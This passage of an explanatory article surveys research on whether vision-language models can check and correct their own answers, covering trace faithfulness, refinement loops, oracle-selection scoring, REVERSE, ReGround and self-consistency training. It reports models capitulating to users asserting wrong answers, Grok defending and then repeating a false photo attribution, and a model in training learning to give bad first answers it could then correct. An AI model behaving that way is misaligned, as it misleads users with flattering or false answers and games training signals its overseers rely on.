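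Attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a model weights most, can be misleading too. In an example from *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a model attended to the food items that differed between two pictures but still called the pictures identical. Changing the image, as in the test with five-legged animals, or changing the reasoning trace gives better evidence of what an answer depends on.

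In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one picture, then replaced it with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They kept the reasoning trace, added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", and let the model continue. On 800 pairs of pictures, the largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model was right 34.1% of the time after the swap, compared with 88.8% when it saw only the new picture. Accuracy fell less for the version without special reasoning training, from 81.1% to 61.3%. The drop was also smaller when less of the old trace was kept.

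When the user sent a separate message asking the reasoning model to check, its accuracy was 85.4%, so the failure wasn't due to an inability to read the new picture. Attention to the image explains part of the difference. In a smaller Qwen3-VL reasoning model, doubling the attention to the image after the swap raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

Images don't normally change in the middle of an answer, so it is somewhat reasonable for a model to rely on what it has already written. The original trace may also have described the first picture accurately. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary traces are invented. It does show that a model can say it is looking again without using what is in the picture. Such statements are common, with words like "wait" appearing in 93 to 97% of the traces from the two reasoning models Shi and colleagues checked.

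*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (Ma, Zhuang et al., 2026) examines contradictions that models wrote themselves, without altering the image. In 42% of the samples from four open reasoning models, the trace contained conflicting observations that the model did not retract. In one trace, the model wrote that a beach sign pointed left and later that all the signs pointed right. Later observations were no more accurate than earlier ones. From one look to the next, 4.2% changed from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right.

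The researchers then took a correct observation and a conflicting wrong one from each trace and repeated them at its end, in both orders. The models answered correctly 82.8% of the time when the correct observation came last, but only 20.9% when the wrong one did. Adding a sentence that pointed out the conflict, without saying which observation was right, raised the lower figure to 66.6%. So the models could often recover the right answer but didn't do so by default.

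Even a successful correction may not come from the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) gave models a false opening thought and found that they sometimes corrected it with common sense. One model reasoned that a kite was unlikely to be lower than a volleyball because kites usually fly high. The same reasoning would be wrong if the kite were lying on the beach.

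Two identical traces can also depend on the image to different degrees. Osaka and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B the same first 64 tokens of a reply under two conditions. The model could use the image while processing the question in the first condition but not in the second. They then cut off access to the image for the rest of the reply. Accuracy fell by 6 points in the first condition and by 14 in the second.

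## Asking a model to check and revise its own answer

In August 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, where a photograph of a starving girl came from. Grok answered that it showed Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen, in October 2018. It actually showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City, where a photographer for the news agency AFP had taken it on August 2, 2025. Orsini and Mahieddine report in *Grok, is that Gaza?* that when users challenged the answer, Grok first replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." It later admitted the error, but the next day it again said the photograph was from Yemen. A French politician who had posted the picture faced accusations of spreading disinformation.

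Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, made the same mistake. The German broadcaster DW found that Grok had also misidentified another picture of a girl in Gaza as coming from Iraq in 2014. Photographs like these may not show where they come from, and a second look can't supply information that the image doesn't contain. Grok's admission didn't last because it was only part of the text of one conversation. It didn't change the model, so the next conversation started with the same learned associations.

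### Checking an answer and giving way to a user

Grok's admission was not self-correction, because users had told it that the answer was wrong. Asking "Are you sure?" is a borderline case. It doesn't suggest another answer, but it does hint that the first one may be wrong, since people rarely ask it about answers they accept.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured how often models give in to a user who is wrong. After a model correctly answered a question about clocks, tissue samples, mathematical figures or photographs of people, they asserted a wrong answer and asked it to reconsider. Averaged over five ways of applying pressure, the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer was 10.8% for Grok-4.2-Reasoning, 23.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44.0% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 51.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.5% for Mistral Small 4. A plain assertion usually worked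 better than an appeal to authority or to what other people think.

These rates don't show how well a model checks its answers. Every first answer was right and every user was wrong, so a model that kept its answer whatever the user said would get a perfect score, but it would also keep a wrong answer when a user pointed out the error. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) distinguished corrections from capitulations and compared each reply with one generated after deleting the user's objection. They ranked eleven leading models by the models' reactions to users who asserted the opposite answer, and again by their reactions to users who only expressed doubt. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

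Studies of text questions disagree about whether it helps to challenge a model's answer without offering an alternative. In *Not One Belief* (2026), such challenges turned right answers into wrong ones and didn't correct the wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that they can lead to corrections if the model has room to reason before it answers.

Models are worse at checking a claim against an image than against text. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) placed a false sentence, such as one giving the wrong colour for a bathroom wall, at the start of a model's reasoning trace. They used only questions that the model could otherwise answer. On everyday photographs, ten open models reached the right answer in an average of 50% of cases after the false sentence, compared with 94% after a neutral one. When a written description replaced the photograph, the models recovered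 from the false sentence in 86% of cases. The description states the colour, so the model only has to compare two sentences, whereas with a photograph it first has to identify the colour.

Lyu and colleagues also moved the false sentence from the trace to the user's message. Some models then recovered more often and others less often, so a model that resists a user's error won't necessarily resist its own. A prompt that told the models to check also made them reject true statements.

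### Repaired and spoiled answers

Asking a model to check its answers can fix wrong ones but also spoil right ones, so whether it helps depends on how many of each it changes. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right. When asked to check every answer, it fixes 6 of the 30 wrong ones but spoils 10 of the 70 right ones, leaving 66 right answers, 4 fewer than before. Reporting only that it "fixed 20% of its mistakes" would be true but misleading, because that leaves out the 10 answers it spoiled.

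If $a$ is the accuracy at first, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s.$$

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.7 × 0.143, or −0.04. Checking raises accuracy only if $r/s$ exceeds $a/(1-a)$. At 70% accuracy, the model has to repair its errors at more than 2.3 times the rate at which it spoils right answers. At 90% it needs more than 9 times the rate, because it has far more right answers to spoil than errors to repair. A less accurate model has fewer right answers to spoil, which may be why asking models to double-check pictures of five-legged animals and altered logos raised their accuracy from 17% to 20%.

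According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models often fail to improve their reasoning when they revise it without outside feedback. With images, an obvious way to provide some feedback is to show the model what its answer looks like on the picture.

### Predict, draw, refine

Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, tested this idea on the task of marking the place that a phrase refers to. Given a photograph and a phrase such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left", the model has to output the coordinates of a box around the right region. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together:

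$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}.$$

A box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. If the true box around a mug is 100 pixels wide and the model draws a box of the same size 30 pixels too far to the right, the IoU is 70/130, or 0.54, and the box counts as correct. With an error of 40 pixels, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the box counts as wrong.

The loop has three steps:

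1. **Predict.** The model writes a short reasoning trace and the coordinates of a box.
2. **Draw.** A program draws this box in transparent red on the photograph and adds the new picture to the model's input, with an instruction to find the errors and correct them.
3. **Refine.** The model examines the red box and outputs a new one.

The program drew a box and the model refined it twice, which gave three boxes per photograph. The model was Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that got 79.6% of the 505 test images right with an ordinary prompt and a single answer.

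Tripathy and Krishnan trained it in two phases. In the supervised phase, they collected the model's own inaccurate boxes and built a path from each one to the true box. A larger model wrote an explanation for every correction along the path, and the small model learned to imitate these examples. They had first tried starting the paths from randomly shifted copies of the true box, but the model then learned to give bad first answers that it could then correct.

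The second phase was reinforcement learning. The model produced eight sequences of boxes for each phrase, and training made the sequences with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the IoU of the last box, plus up to 0.1 for giving the boxes in a readable format.

After this training, accuracy seemed to rise by 2.4 points to 82.0%. In an earlier version of the paper, Tripathy and Krishnan concluded from this figure that the method worked. They then scored the same boxes differently and concluded that it didn't.

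### The best of three boxes, chosen with the answer key

The 82.0% depends on oracle selection. For each photograph, the scoring program compared all three boxes with the true one and kept the closest. If the boxes for one photograph have IoUs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the program keeps the first, and the score doesn't show that the later answers were worse. If the IoUs are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, it keeps the second and records a successful correction. The first box is always one of the candidates, so this score can never be lower than the score for first answers, and even random extra boxes could raise it.

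A user who doesn't know the right answer needs some other rule for choosing a box. The table compares the results of several such rules with the oracle's.

| Box that counts as the answer | Correct after supervised training (%) | Correct after both phases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The first | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| The last | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| The first that overlaps the previous one by at least 0.9 IoU | 64.4 | 75.6 |
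| The first that has moved only slightly | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| The one with the model's highest confidence | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| The closest to the true box (oracle) | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Every usable rule that let the model revise its answer did worse than keeping the first box.

These percentages also limit how many answers the loop could have repaired or spoiled. After supervised training, the first box was right for 402 photographs, the last for 323, and at least one of the three for 414. So the loop repaired at most 12 of the 103 wrong answers and spoiled between 79 and 91 right ones. After both training phases, it repaired at most 13 and spoiled between 28 and 41. Reinforcement learning mainly taught the model to change its first box less, so the loop spoiled fewer right answers but still produced no net gain.

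*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) similarly reports that under standard reinforcement learning, at most 0.3% of samples contained a real correction, even when the researchers inserted words such as "Wait". Right answers rarely became wrong either, because the models kept their first answers.

In the loop, the untrained model's last box was right for only 17.0% of the photographs, which Tripathy and Krishnan describe as a collapse of 63 points. Their full results show that bad revisions explain little of this drop. With the longer prompt that the loop requires, even the first box was right only 41.4% of the time, and many of the last replies contained no readable box. Scoring the last readable box instead gives 48.7%, the same as the oracle's score for this model, so the model didn't replace right boxes with readable wrong ones. Tripathy and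 Krishnan treat this scoring rule as partly an oracle, but a program can detect an unreadable box without knowing the right answer. A user would have received the 17.0% result, but that figure mostly reflects trouble with the prompt and the output format.

### Can the model tell which box is right?

A loop that sometimes produces a better box could still be useful if the model could tell which box was better. Tripathy and Krishnan drew each box on the photograph, asked the trained model whether it was correct, and used the probability of "yes" as the model's confidence. The correlation between confidence and IoU was 0.23 after supervised training and 0.22 after both phases, so confidence explained only about 5% of the variation in box quality. The average confidence was about 0.40, although most boxes were right.

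After both phases, the most confident box was the best one for 84.6% of the photographs. Always choosing the first box would have been more reliable, because it was the best one for 90%.

In another test, the model's first answer stayed in the text, but the box drawn on the picture was either the model's own, the true box or a mirror image of the true box. After supervised training, the average IoU of the next answer was 0.63 with the model's own box, 0.64 with the true one and 0.55 with the mirrored one. The trained models repaired 14 to 18% of their wrong answers when shown the true box, compared with 11 to 13% when shown their own.

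Tripathy and Krishnan conclude that the loop doesn't read the drawn box at all. The test can't establish this, because the instruction presented the red box as an earlier attempt with errors to correct, and following it could have led a model away from the true box. The text also still contained the coordinates of the model's first answer, which contradicted the drawing. The result does show that this loop can't make use of good visual feedback, even though the mirrored box made its answers worse.

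Larger commercial models' ratings of their own work are also unreliable on some tasks. *AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) had 13 model versions classify 1,500 sets of telescope images and rate their own reasoning from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave itself the highest average rating, 4.89, but got only 41.9% of the classifications right. Claude Opus 4.7 gave itself the lowest, 3.99, although its reasoning version was the most accurate at 60.6%. The ratings are for the quality of the explanation, not the chance that the classification is right, but a user still can't use them to find doubtful answers if nearly all answers get top marks.

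Asking a model simple questions about objects looks more promising. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 whether each object it had invented in 500 captions was in the picture. Removing the objects that the model now said were absent lowered the share of captions with an absent object from 49.0% to 36.0%. The other reported scores imply that the model denied about four in ten of the invented objects and confirmed the rest. The test left out the real objects in the captions, so it doesn't show how many of those the model would also have denied.

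### Reporting a gain that users can get

Tripathy and Krishnan propose that researchers report three scores for any method that revises its answers: the accuracy of the first answer, the accuracy under the best usable stopping rule, and the oracle's accuracy. Researchers should fix the list of rules in advance. Two differences then summarise the result:

$$g = \max_{\pi \neq \text{first}} m_\pi - m_{\text{first}}, \qquad \Delta = m_{\text{oracle}} - \max_{\pi} m_\pi.$$

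$m_\pi$ is the accuracy under stopping rule $\pi$. The first difference, $g$, is the accuracy a user gains by letting the model revise. The second, $\Delta$, is the part of the oracle's score that no tested rule can reach. For its own models, the paper reports a $g$ of −11.1 points after supervised training and −3.8 after both phases. These figures exclude the rule that uses the model's confidence, which would improve them to −7.3 and −3.2. $\Delta$ is 2.4 and 2.6 points, respectively, as large as the apparent improvement.

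The protocol would be useful for other tasks, but the negative result covers only one 4-billion-parameter model, 2,400 training examples, two refinements and phrases that refer to a single object. The model also had to verify its own boxes, and the experiment used only one wording of the question. Tripathy and Krishnan expect that a separately trained verifier might do better.

### Scoring criticism and correction separately

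In *VISCO*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared many more models and tasks. They collected 1,645 answers, each with a few sentences of reasoning, and had three annotators mark every sentence as right or wrong and explain the errors. They then asked 24 models to criticise the answers in the same way. In a separate task, the models had to correct the answers using either their own criticism or the annotators'.

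GPT-4o was the best critic among the models, scoring 52.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines judgments of answers and sentences with explanations. People scored 86.5. The models were worse at criticising perception than reasoning, while people were slightly better at criticising perception. The models also tended to accept their inputs as correct. LLaVA-1.6-34B, for example, marked only 5.7% of them as incorrect.

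Wu and colleagues score correction as the share of wrong answers that a model fixes minus the share of right answers that it makes wrong. GPT-4o scored 76.2 points with the annotators' criticism and 28.8 with its own, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 33.4 and −10.2. Models can therefore correct far more errors when somebody tells them what is wrong, which agrees with Tripathy and Krishnan's conclusion that verification is the main obstacle. But the difference overstates how much better checking could help, because explaining an error can come close to giving the right answer.

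A positive score also doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. In the example with 100 questions, the model repaired 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 14.3% of its right ones. It would score 5.7 points, even though it ended up with fewer right answers. The answers in VISCO have a similar split, with 1,143 right and 502 wrong. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 5.5 points, so it would have lost accuracy if it spoiled more than about 4% of the right answers.

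Most of the models weren't correcting their own answers. All 24 received the same set of answers, which came from seven models, including GPT-4o. A strong model may fix a weaker model's answer by solving the question itself, which doesn't show that it could find its own mistakes. This may explain some of the commercial models' success.

Wu and colleagues improved the criticism by turning each claim in the reasoning into a separate question about the image. With this method, GPT-4o's correction score rose from 28.8 to 34.9.

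### When a yes-or-no check helps

Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) also used narrow questions in *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?*, but reached a more positive conclusion than Tripathy and Krishnan. The model received a marked region of a photograph and had to name what was in it, the reverse of drawing a box.

After each answer, the program showed the same model a crop of the region in a new conversation and asked a question such as "Does this cropped image contain 'wall'? Answer yes or no." If the model answered no, the program told it that its label was wrong and asked for another. In one example, the label changed from "toilet" to "tub" and then to the correct "sink". Liao and colleagues justify the method on their conference poster with the principle that verification is easier than generation.

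The study compared this check with a general request to review and refine the answer, and with perfect feedback from a program that had the right label. The table shows accuracy on 488 regions from ADE20k, a collection of crowded scenes. The figures come from the study's earlier version, *Can Feedback Enhance Semantic Grounding in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024).

| Model | First answer (%) | "Review and refine" (%) | Yes-or-no check (%) | Perfect feedback (%) |
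|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 35.9 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 53.2 |
| ViP-LLaVA | 35.9 | 25.7 | 36.5 | 53.1 |
| CogVLM | 16.0 | 9.1 | 18.6 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4V | 40.4 | 23.0 | 42.4 | 53.3 |

The general request lowered every model's accuracy here, and the narrow check raised it. Some of the improvement may come from the crop, which gave the models a closer view of the region that the general request didn't provide. The gains are also small, and GPT-4V's corresponds to about 10 regions. The scoring was noisy because a program matched the models' free wording to a fixed list of labels. When one of the researchers checked 100 of LLaVA-1.5's answers, only 77 of the matches were correct. The final version of the study reports gains of up to 8.4 points.

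The narrow check was right about 64% of the time for LLaVA-1.5, according to the supplement by Liao and colleagues. This is no better than rejecting every answer, since 64% of the answers were wrong. The check could still help because the model had few right answers to spoil. At an initial accuracy of 36%, revision raises accuracy if the model corrects wrong answers at just over half the rate at which it spoils right ones. Tripathy and Krishnan's model started at 79.6%, so it would have to correct wrong answers at almost four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Both studies can therefore be right, since the same check may help a model with low initial accuracy and harm one with high initial accuracy.

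Perfect feedback is another form of oracle selection. The program keeps right answers and asks the model again about wrong ones, so accuracy cannot fall and a lucky guess counts as a correction. The perfect-feedback column in the table is therefore an upper limit on what a better verifier could achieve with these models. Even after five rounds of being told exactly which of its labels were wrong, LLaVA-1.5 still mislabeled 47% of the regions. Liao and colleagues found that GPT-4V and the newer GPT-4o also made limited use of perfect feedback. A better verifier would have kept these models from changing right answers to wrong ones, but it would not have supplied the right answers they were missing.

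## Methods that help a model find and correct its errors

Tripathy and Krishnan's refinement loop failed mainly because the model couldn't tell its good boxes from its bad ones. Later methods try to address this by training a model to recognise its doubtful statements or by giving it new information, such as an enlarged part of the picture or another program's assessment.

### Backing up in the middle of a description

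*Generate, but Verify* introduces REVERSE, a method that lets a model go back and rewrite a doubtful phrase before the user sees it. When describing the kitchen table, for example, the model might write "a keyboard and a mouse", flag "a mouse" as doubtful, go back to "a keyboard" and continue with "and a white mug".

The new dataset has 1.3 million samples, expanded from the 665,000 used to train LLaVA-1.5. It contains 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million false ones. Simple rules produced most of the false answers to yes-or-no and counting questions. For longer answers, GPT-4o mini swapped one phrase for a plausible wrong one, such as "a green glass bottle" for "a red plastic cup".

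Special markers show the model which phrases to trust. One marker opens each important phrase, a second closes a supported phrase, and a third closes a false one. A false answer stops right after the third marker, so the model doesn't practise continuing from a false statement. The training loss also skips the false words themselves:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log P(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}).$$

Here $X$ is the image and question, $y_i$ is a token of the answer, and $w_i$ is 0 inside a false phrase and 1 elsewhere, so the model learns to mark the green bottle as false without learning to write it.

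While the model replies, a program checks the probability of the "false" marker at the end of each phrase. If it exceeds a threshold, the program takes these steps:

1. It returns to the end of the last supported phrase and lets the model write again, with more randomness.
2. After 10 failed attempts, it returns to the last punctuation mark instead.
3. After 50 attempts in total, it keeps the text and warns the user that it found a hallucination it couldn't correct.

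The method can also list the doubtful phrases in the prompt as a hint. For the LLaVA models, a 0.3% probability of the "false" marker is enough to trigger a rewrite. The threshold is this low because the probability usually stays low even for hallucinations, so waiting for the model to write the marker would miss most of them.

### What REVERSE gains and loses

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. AMBER is another benchmark of image descriptions. Coverage is the share of annotated objects that a description mentions.

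| Version | MSCOCO captions with an absent object (%) | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 | 36.4 | 51.0 |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.003 | 37.0 | 30.4 | 52.2 |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.0003 | 13.6 | 10.2 | 26.9 |

The stricter threshold removes most of the remaining hallucinations, but also half of the content. Coverage and the share of mentioned objects that are absent give a rough estimate of this trade-off. For every 100 annotated objects, the default version mentions 52 and hallucinates about three others, while the strict version mentions 27 and hallucinates about one. The strict version therefore loses about eleven real objects for each hallucinated one it avoids.

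REVERSE's reported gain of "up to 12%" on CHAIR is relative to the best competing method. For LLaVA-MORE, a version of LLaVA with a newer language model, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, or 1.6 percentage points. On AMBER, a competing method that encourages LLaVA-1.5 to write shorter descriptions hallucinated in 22.7% of them, a lower rate than REVERSE's at its default threshold, but its coverage was 3 percentage points lower.

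A deployed system could obtain these gains, because the program uses the model's own probabilities rather than the right answer. The gains depend on the rewriting, since training alone left 36.3% of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination, and rewriting lowered that share to about 30%. But a company would have to retrain its model and change how it generates text, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't do.

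How much computing this adds is less clear. *Generate, but Verify* calls the overhead minimal, since each check needs only a probability. But the program backtracked in 63% of 1,004 AMBER descriptions, and every rewrite takes extra time. The paper also says that only about 1.5% of cases contained hallucinations and that one rewrite resolved over half of these. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 30.4% in its main results.

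The other headline figure, a 34% improvement on HaloQuest, is also relative. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 45.1%, a gain of 11.6 points. It rose by 17.5 points on questions with false premises and 29.1 on questions with insufficient context, but fell by 9.8 on questions about details that are visible but hard to make out. Someone who asks about small print might therefore get fewer useful answers.

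Part of this gain may come from an extra instruction. REVERSE often produced an empty reply to an unanswerable question, and a second prompt then told the model to point out the false premise or missing information instead of answering. The competing methods received only the benchmark's prompts. An empty reply is a useful warning, but a fairer comparison would give the other methods a similar second prompt whenever they seemed unsure.

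REVERSE did not help with yes-or-no questions, where a one-word answer leaves the model almost nothing to go back and revise. LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on POPE was 85.9% both with and without REVERSE.

### Looking again at a named detail

*ReGround* (Peng, Lv and Hu, 2026) trained a model to write down what it should check before looking at the image again. After its first attempt at a geometry problem, for example, the model may write that it needs to check whether two lines are parallel. The program then supplies the same image again after this note, and the model reasons further before giving its final answer. The model can also skip the second look.

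The training set for Qwen2.5-VL-7B contained 68,477 examples, about half of them without a second look. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the notes in these examples, under instructions not to reveal the answer. The smaller model learned to write its own notes and later worked without the larger one. A phase of reinforcement learning followed.

To find out what caused the improvement, Peng and colleagues trained several versions. MathVista consists of mathematics questions with pictures.

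| Training | MathVista (%) | HallusionBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 64.7 |
| Same examples, merged into one round | 68.8 | 66.1 |
| Second round without the image | 69.1 | 66.8 |
| Second round with the image | 70.6 | 69.7 |
| Second round without the image, plus reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 68.3 |
| Second round with the image, plus reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 71.5 |

Without the second look at the image, training on good data barely improved the MathVista score and added 1.4 points on HallusionBench. But the image accounts for only part of the gain. With reinforcement learning, the version that reread only its own text achieved about half of the full improvement on HallusionBench.

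The content of the note also mattered. Replacing it with "Please look at the image again carefully" lowered accuracy to 67.4% on MathVista and 62.6% on HallusionBench, both below the untrained model's scores. Liao and colleagues likewise found that general requests to review an answer were harmful. But the model here had trained on specific notes, so the drop could have come from the new note's vagueness, its unfamiliarity, or both.

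Peng and colleagues also counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong, which many studies leave out. On MathVista, these were 5.4% and 1.6% of all answers. The model therefore corrected 17% of its errors and spoiled 2.3% of its right answers, so the first rate was about 7 times the second. The model started at 68.2% accuracy, where any ratio above 2.1 is an improvement.

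On HallusionBench, the same counts imply a gain of 5.7 points instead of the reported 6.8. The counts match the reported accuracy in the researchers' other settings, so the reported gain may be wrong. A gain of 5.7 points would still be a considerable improvement.

Restraint seems important. In a version that took a second look at 74% of the MathVista questions, spoiled answers slightly outnumbered repaired ones. The final model looked again at 45%. Its rewards don't explain this restraint. It earned 1.0 for a right answer after a second look and 0.6 for one without, and 0.4 and −0.1 for wrong answers. If the model is right with probability $p$ either way, the expected rewards are

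$$0.4 + 0.6p \quad\text{with a second look and}\quad -0.1 + 0.7p \quad\text{without.}$$

The first is always larger, so the model is rewarded for looking again even when this doesn't improve the answer. The restraint more likely comes from the many single-round examples in the first phase, since the second phase penalised the model for moving far from what it had learned in the first. Tripathy and Krishnan's loop required two refinements for every photograph, which may be one reason it made so many right answers wrong.

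A deployed system can also get this gain, because it needs neither the larger model nor the right answer. On a mixture of three benchmarks, the average time per question rose from 0.79 to 1.39 seconds. But a second copy of the image can't restore a detail the image encoder lost.

### Training on a model's contradictions

A model may describe a potted plant that isn't there and then answer "no" when asked whether the picture contains one. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* uses such contradictions as training data. The model writes three captions for each picture. A program turns every object in them into a short question, such as "Is there a knife in the image?", and asks the same model. Training then favours the caption with fewer "no" answers.

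The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred caption and $y^-$ is the other one. The model being trained assigns a caption probability $p_\theta$ given the picture, and its original version assigns probability $p_{\text{ref}}$. The parameter $\beta$ scales the difference, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred caption becomes more probable relative to the other.

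This method works only if the short answers are reliable. The researchers checked 100 of LLaVA-1.5's short answers by hand. Its "no" answers were correct 94% of the time for objects, 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. These figures don't measure how many errors the questions find. In the earlier test with 500 captions, LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" for only about four in ten of the objects it had hallucinated. The method can't detect an error that the model repeats in its short answer. But the ranking doesn't need to find every error, as long as the worse caption tends to get more "no" answers.

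After training on about 46,600 such pairs, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 10.3% of its AMBER descriptions, and coverage barely changed. The paper's introduction compares this with 36.4% for the original model, but the paper's own baseline elsewhere is 29.4%, so the improvement may be 19 points instead of 26. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 26.6% to 25.2%. The method may do much less for models that already hallucinate less than LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023.

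Counting denials also favours captions that make fewer claims. Requiring the preferred caption to contain at least as many claims as the other raised coverage to 57.8%, but 25.9% of the descriptions contained a hallucination. This version still beat the original model on both measures and might suit a user who wants a full description.

The questions are needed only for training, so a deployed model keeps these gains without extra computation. The method relies on GPT-4 to turn statements about attributes and relations into short questions, but not to judge the answers.

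### Enlarging the doubtful regions

It is also possible to leave the model's weights alone. Sanogo and Ardiccioni (2025), in *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence*, look for signs of uncertainty in an answer and then show the model enlarged parts of the picture. They combine four signals:

$$u = 0.30\,u_{\text{token}} + 0.25\,u_{\text{attention}} + 0.25\,u_{\text{meaning}} + 0.20\,u_{\text{hedging}}.$$

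The first measures how undecided the model was between possible next tokens, and the second how widely its attention spread over the image. The third measures how much the meaning changes when the model answers several times. The last is the share of words like "possibly" and "seems" in the answer. It has little influence, since five such words in a 100-word answer add only 0.01 to the score, and the threshold for a closer look is 0.3.

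If the score exceeds the threshold, the program finds regions that received little attention, crops and enlarges them, and prompts the model with narrow questions about them. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially gave an 85% probability that there was a fork on a cluttered table that had none. After two rounds of enlarged views, the probability fell to 12%.

Accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 75.9 to 80.6%, while the share of yes answers fell from 68.2 to 56.4%. Since half of the questions are about objects that are present, these figures imply that the model wrongly answered yes to about 26% of the questions about absent objects, down from about 42%. It also correctly answered yes to fewer of the questions about present objects, about 87% instead of 94%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to say no. Cropping can cause this directly, because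 a fork elsewhere on the table will not appear in an enlarged view of the wrong corner.

An ablation offers some support for the idea that the model needed a better view. Accuracy was 78.1% without enlargement and 77.2% when refinement was random instead of guided by uncertainty. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open questions, the hallucination rate fell from 38.5% to 28.7%, a difference of only nine or ten questions.

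The procedure does not use the correct answer, so it could run in a deployed system. However, it needs access to attention weights and token probabilities, and it raised the average time per answer from about 3 to 8 seconds. Sanogo and Ardiccioni tested only one model. They report that enlarged views help little when the model detects something but misinterprets it, for example by mistaking a walking person for a running one.

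### Detectors, tools and larger critics

A separate program may catch errors that the model misses. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines such outside checks with self-correction in a method called AVES-DPO. Two object detectors check every object in a description, and the method accepts their result only if they agree. Two larger vision-language models settle the unclear cases and check attributes and relations. The original model then uses these findings to rewrite its description and adds missing details. The detectors and larger models check the result again, and the method discards descriptions that keep failing. Each remaining rewrite becomes the preferred text in a DPO pair.

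Other models find the errors and the model itself only does the rewriting, although the paper describes the feedback as coming from the model itself. Letting the model do its own rewriting makes sense because texts by GPT-4V contain wording that the smaller model would rarely produce. LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 12.2% of its captions after training on 5,200 pairs with its own rewrites, compared with 38.4% after training on the same number of pairs with GPT-4V's rewrites. This comparison is fair only if GPT-4V's texts passed the same repeated checks as the model's own.

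Some other scores again got worse. Coverage on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. On MME, a general test, the 7B model improved slightly, but the 13B model fell from 1,528 to 1,364. The 13B model's score for reading text dropped from 132.5 to 72.5, so a blind user asking it about the biscuit label would be worse off, even though it invents fewer objects.

Lim and colleagues also used the checks directly, without training. The share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 51.4% to 40.2% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 50.4% to 25.4% for the 13B model and from 29.0% to 23.9% for GPT-4V, so outside checks can help even a stronger model. The 7B model benefited less than the 13B model, which fits the earlier evidence that weak models make limited use of good feedback.

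Correcting errors with outside models does not always work better than self-correction. *Generate, but Verify* compares REVERSE with Woodpecker, which uses detectors and other models to correct a finished description once. Both left a hallucination in 30.4% of LLaVA-1.5's AMBER descriptions, but Woodpecker covered fewer objects (48.9% against 52.2%). On MSCOCO, 45.8% of Woodpecker's captions named an absent object, compared with 37.0% for REVERSE. Unlike Woodpecker, REVERSE can stop an error before later sentences build on it.

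Tools also have mixed results. Thyme, a model that writes and runs code to crop images or make calculations, scored 64.7% on the three benchmarks where ReGround scored 66.1%, and took 2.41 seconds per question compared with ReGround's 1.39. On V*Bench, which asks about small details, Thyme scored 83.5% and ReGround 83.2%. Enlarging an image helps when a detail is too small for the model to make out, but adds little when the model has misunderstood a diagram.

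A larger critic can help more than self-consistency training on open questions. RLAIF-V has a 34-billion-parameter model judge the statements of a smaller one. On MMHal-Bench, 32.3% of answers contained hallucinations with RLAIF-V, compared with 44.8% with self-consistency training. Self-consistency training did better on object descriptions. According to *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, RLAIF-V also generates 32 answers at inference and chooses one, which takes far more computation than generating a single answer.

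In ReGround, once the small model had learned what to check, notes from the 72-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.8 points more than the small model's own notes.

### A test made only of old mistakes

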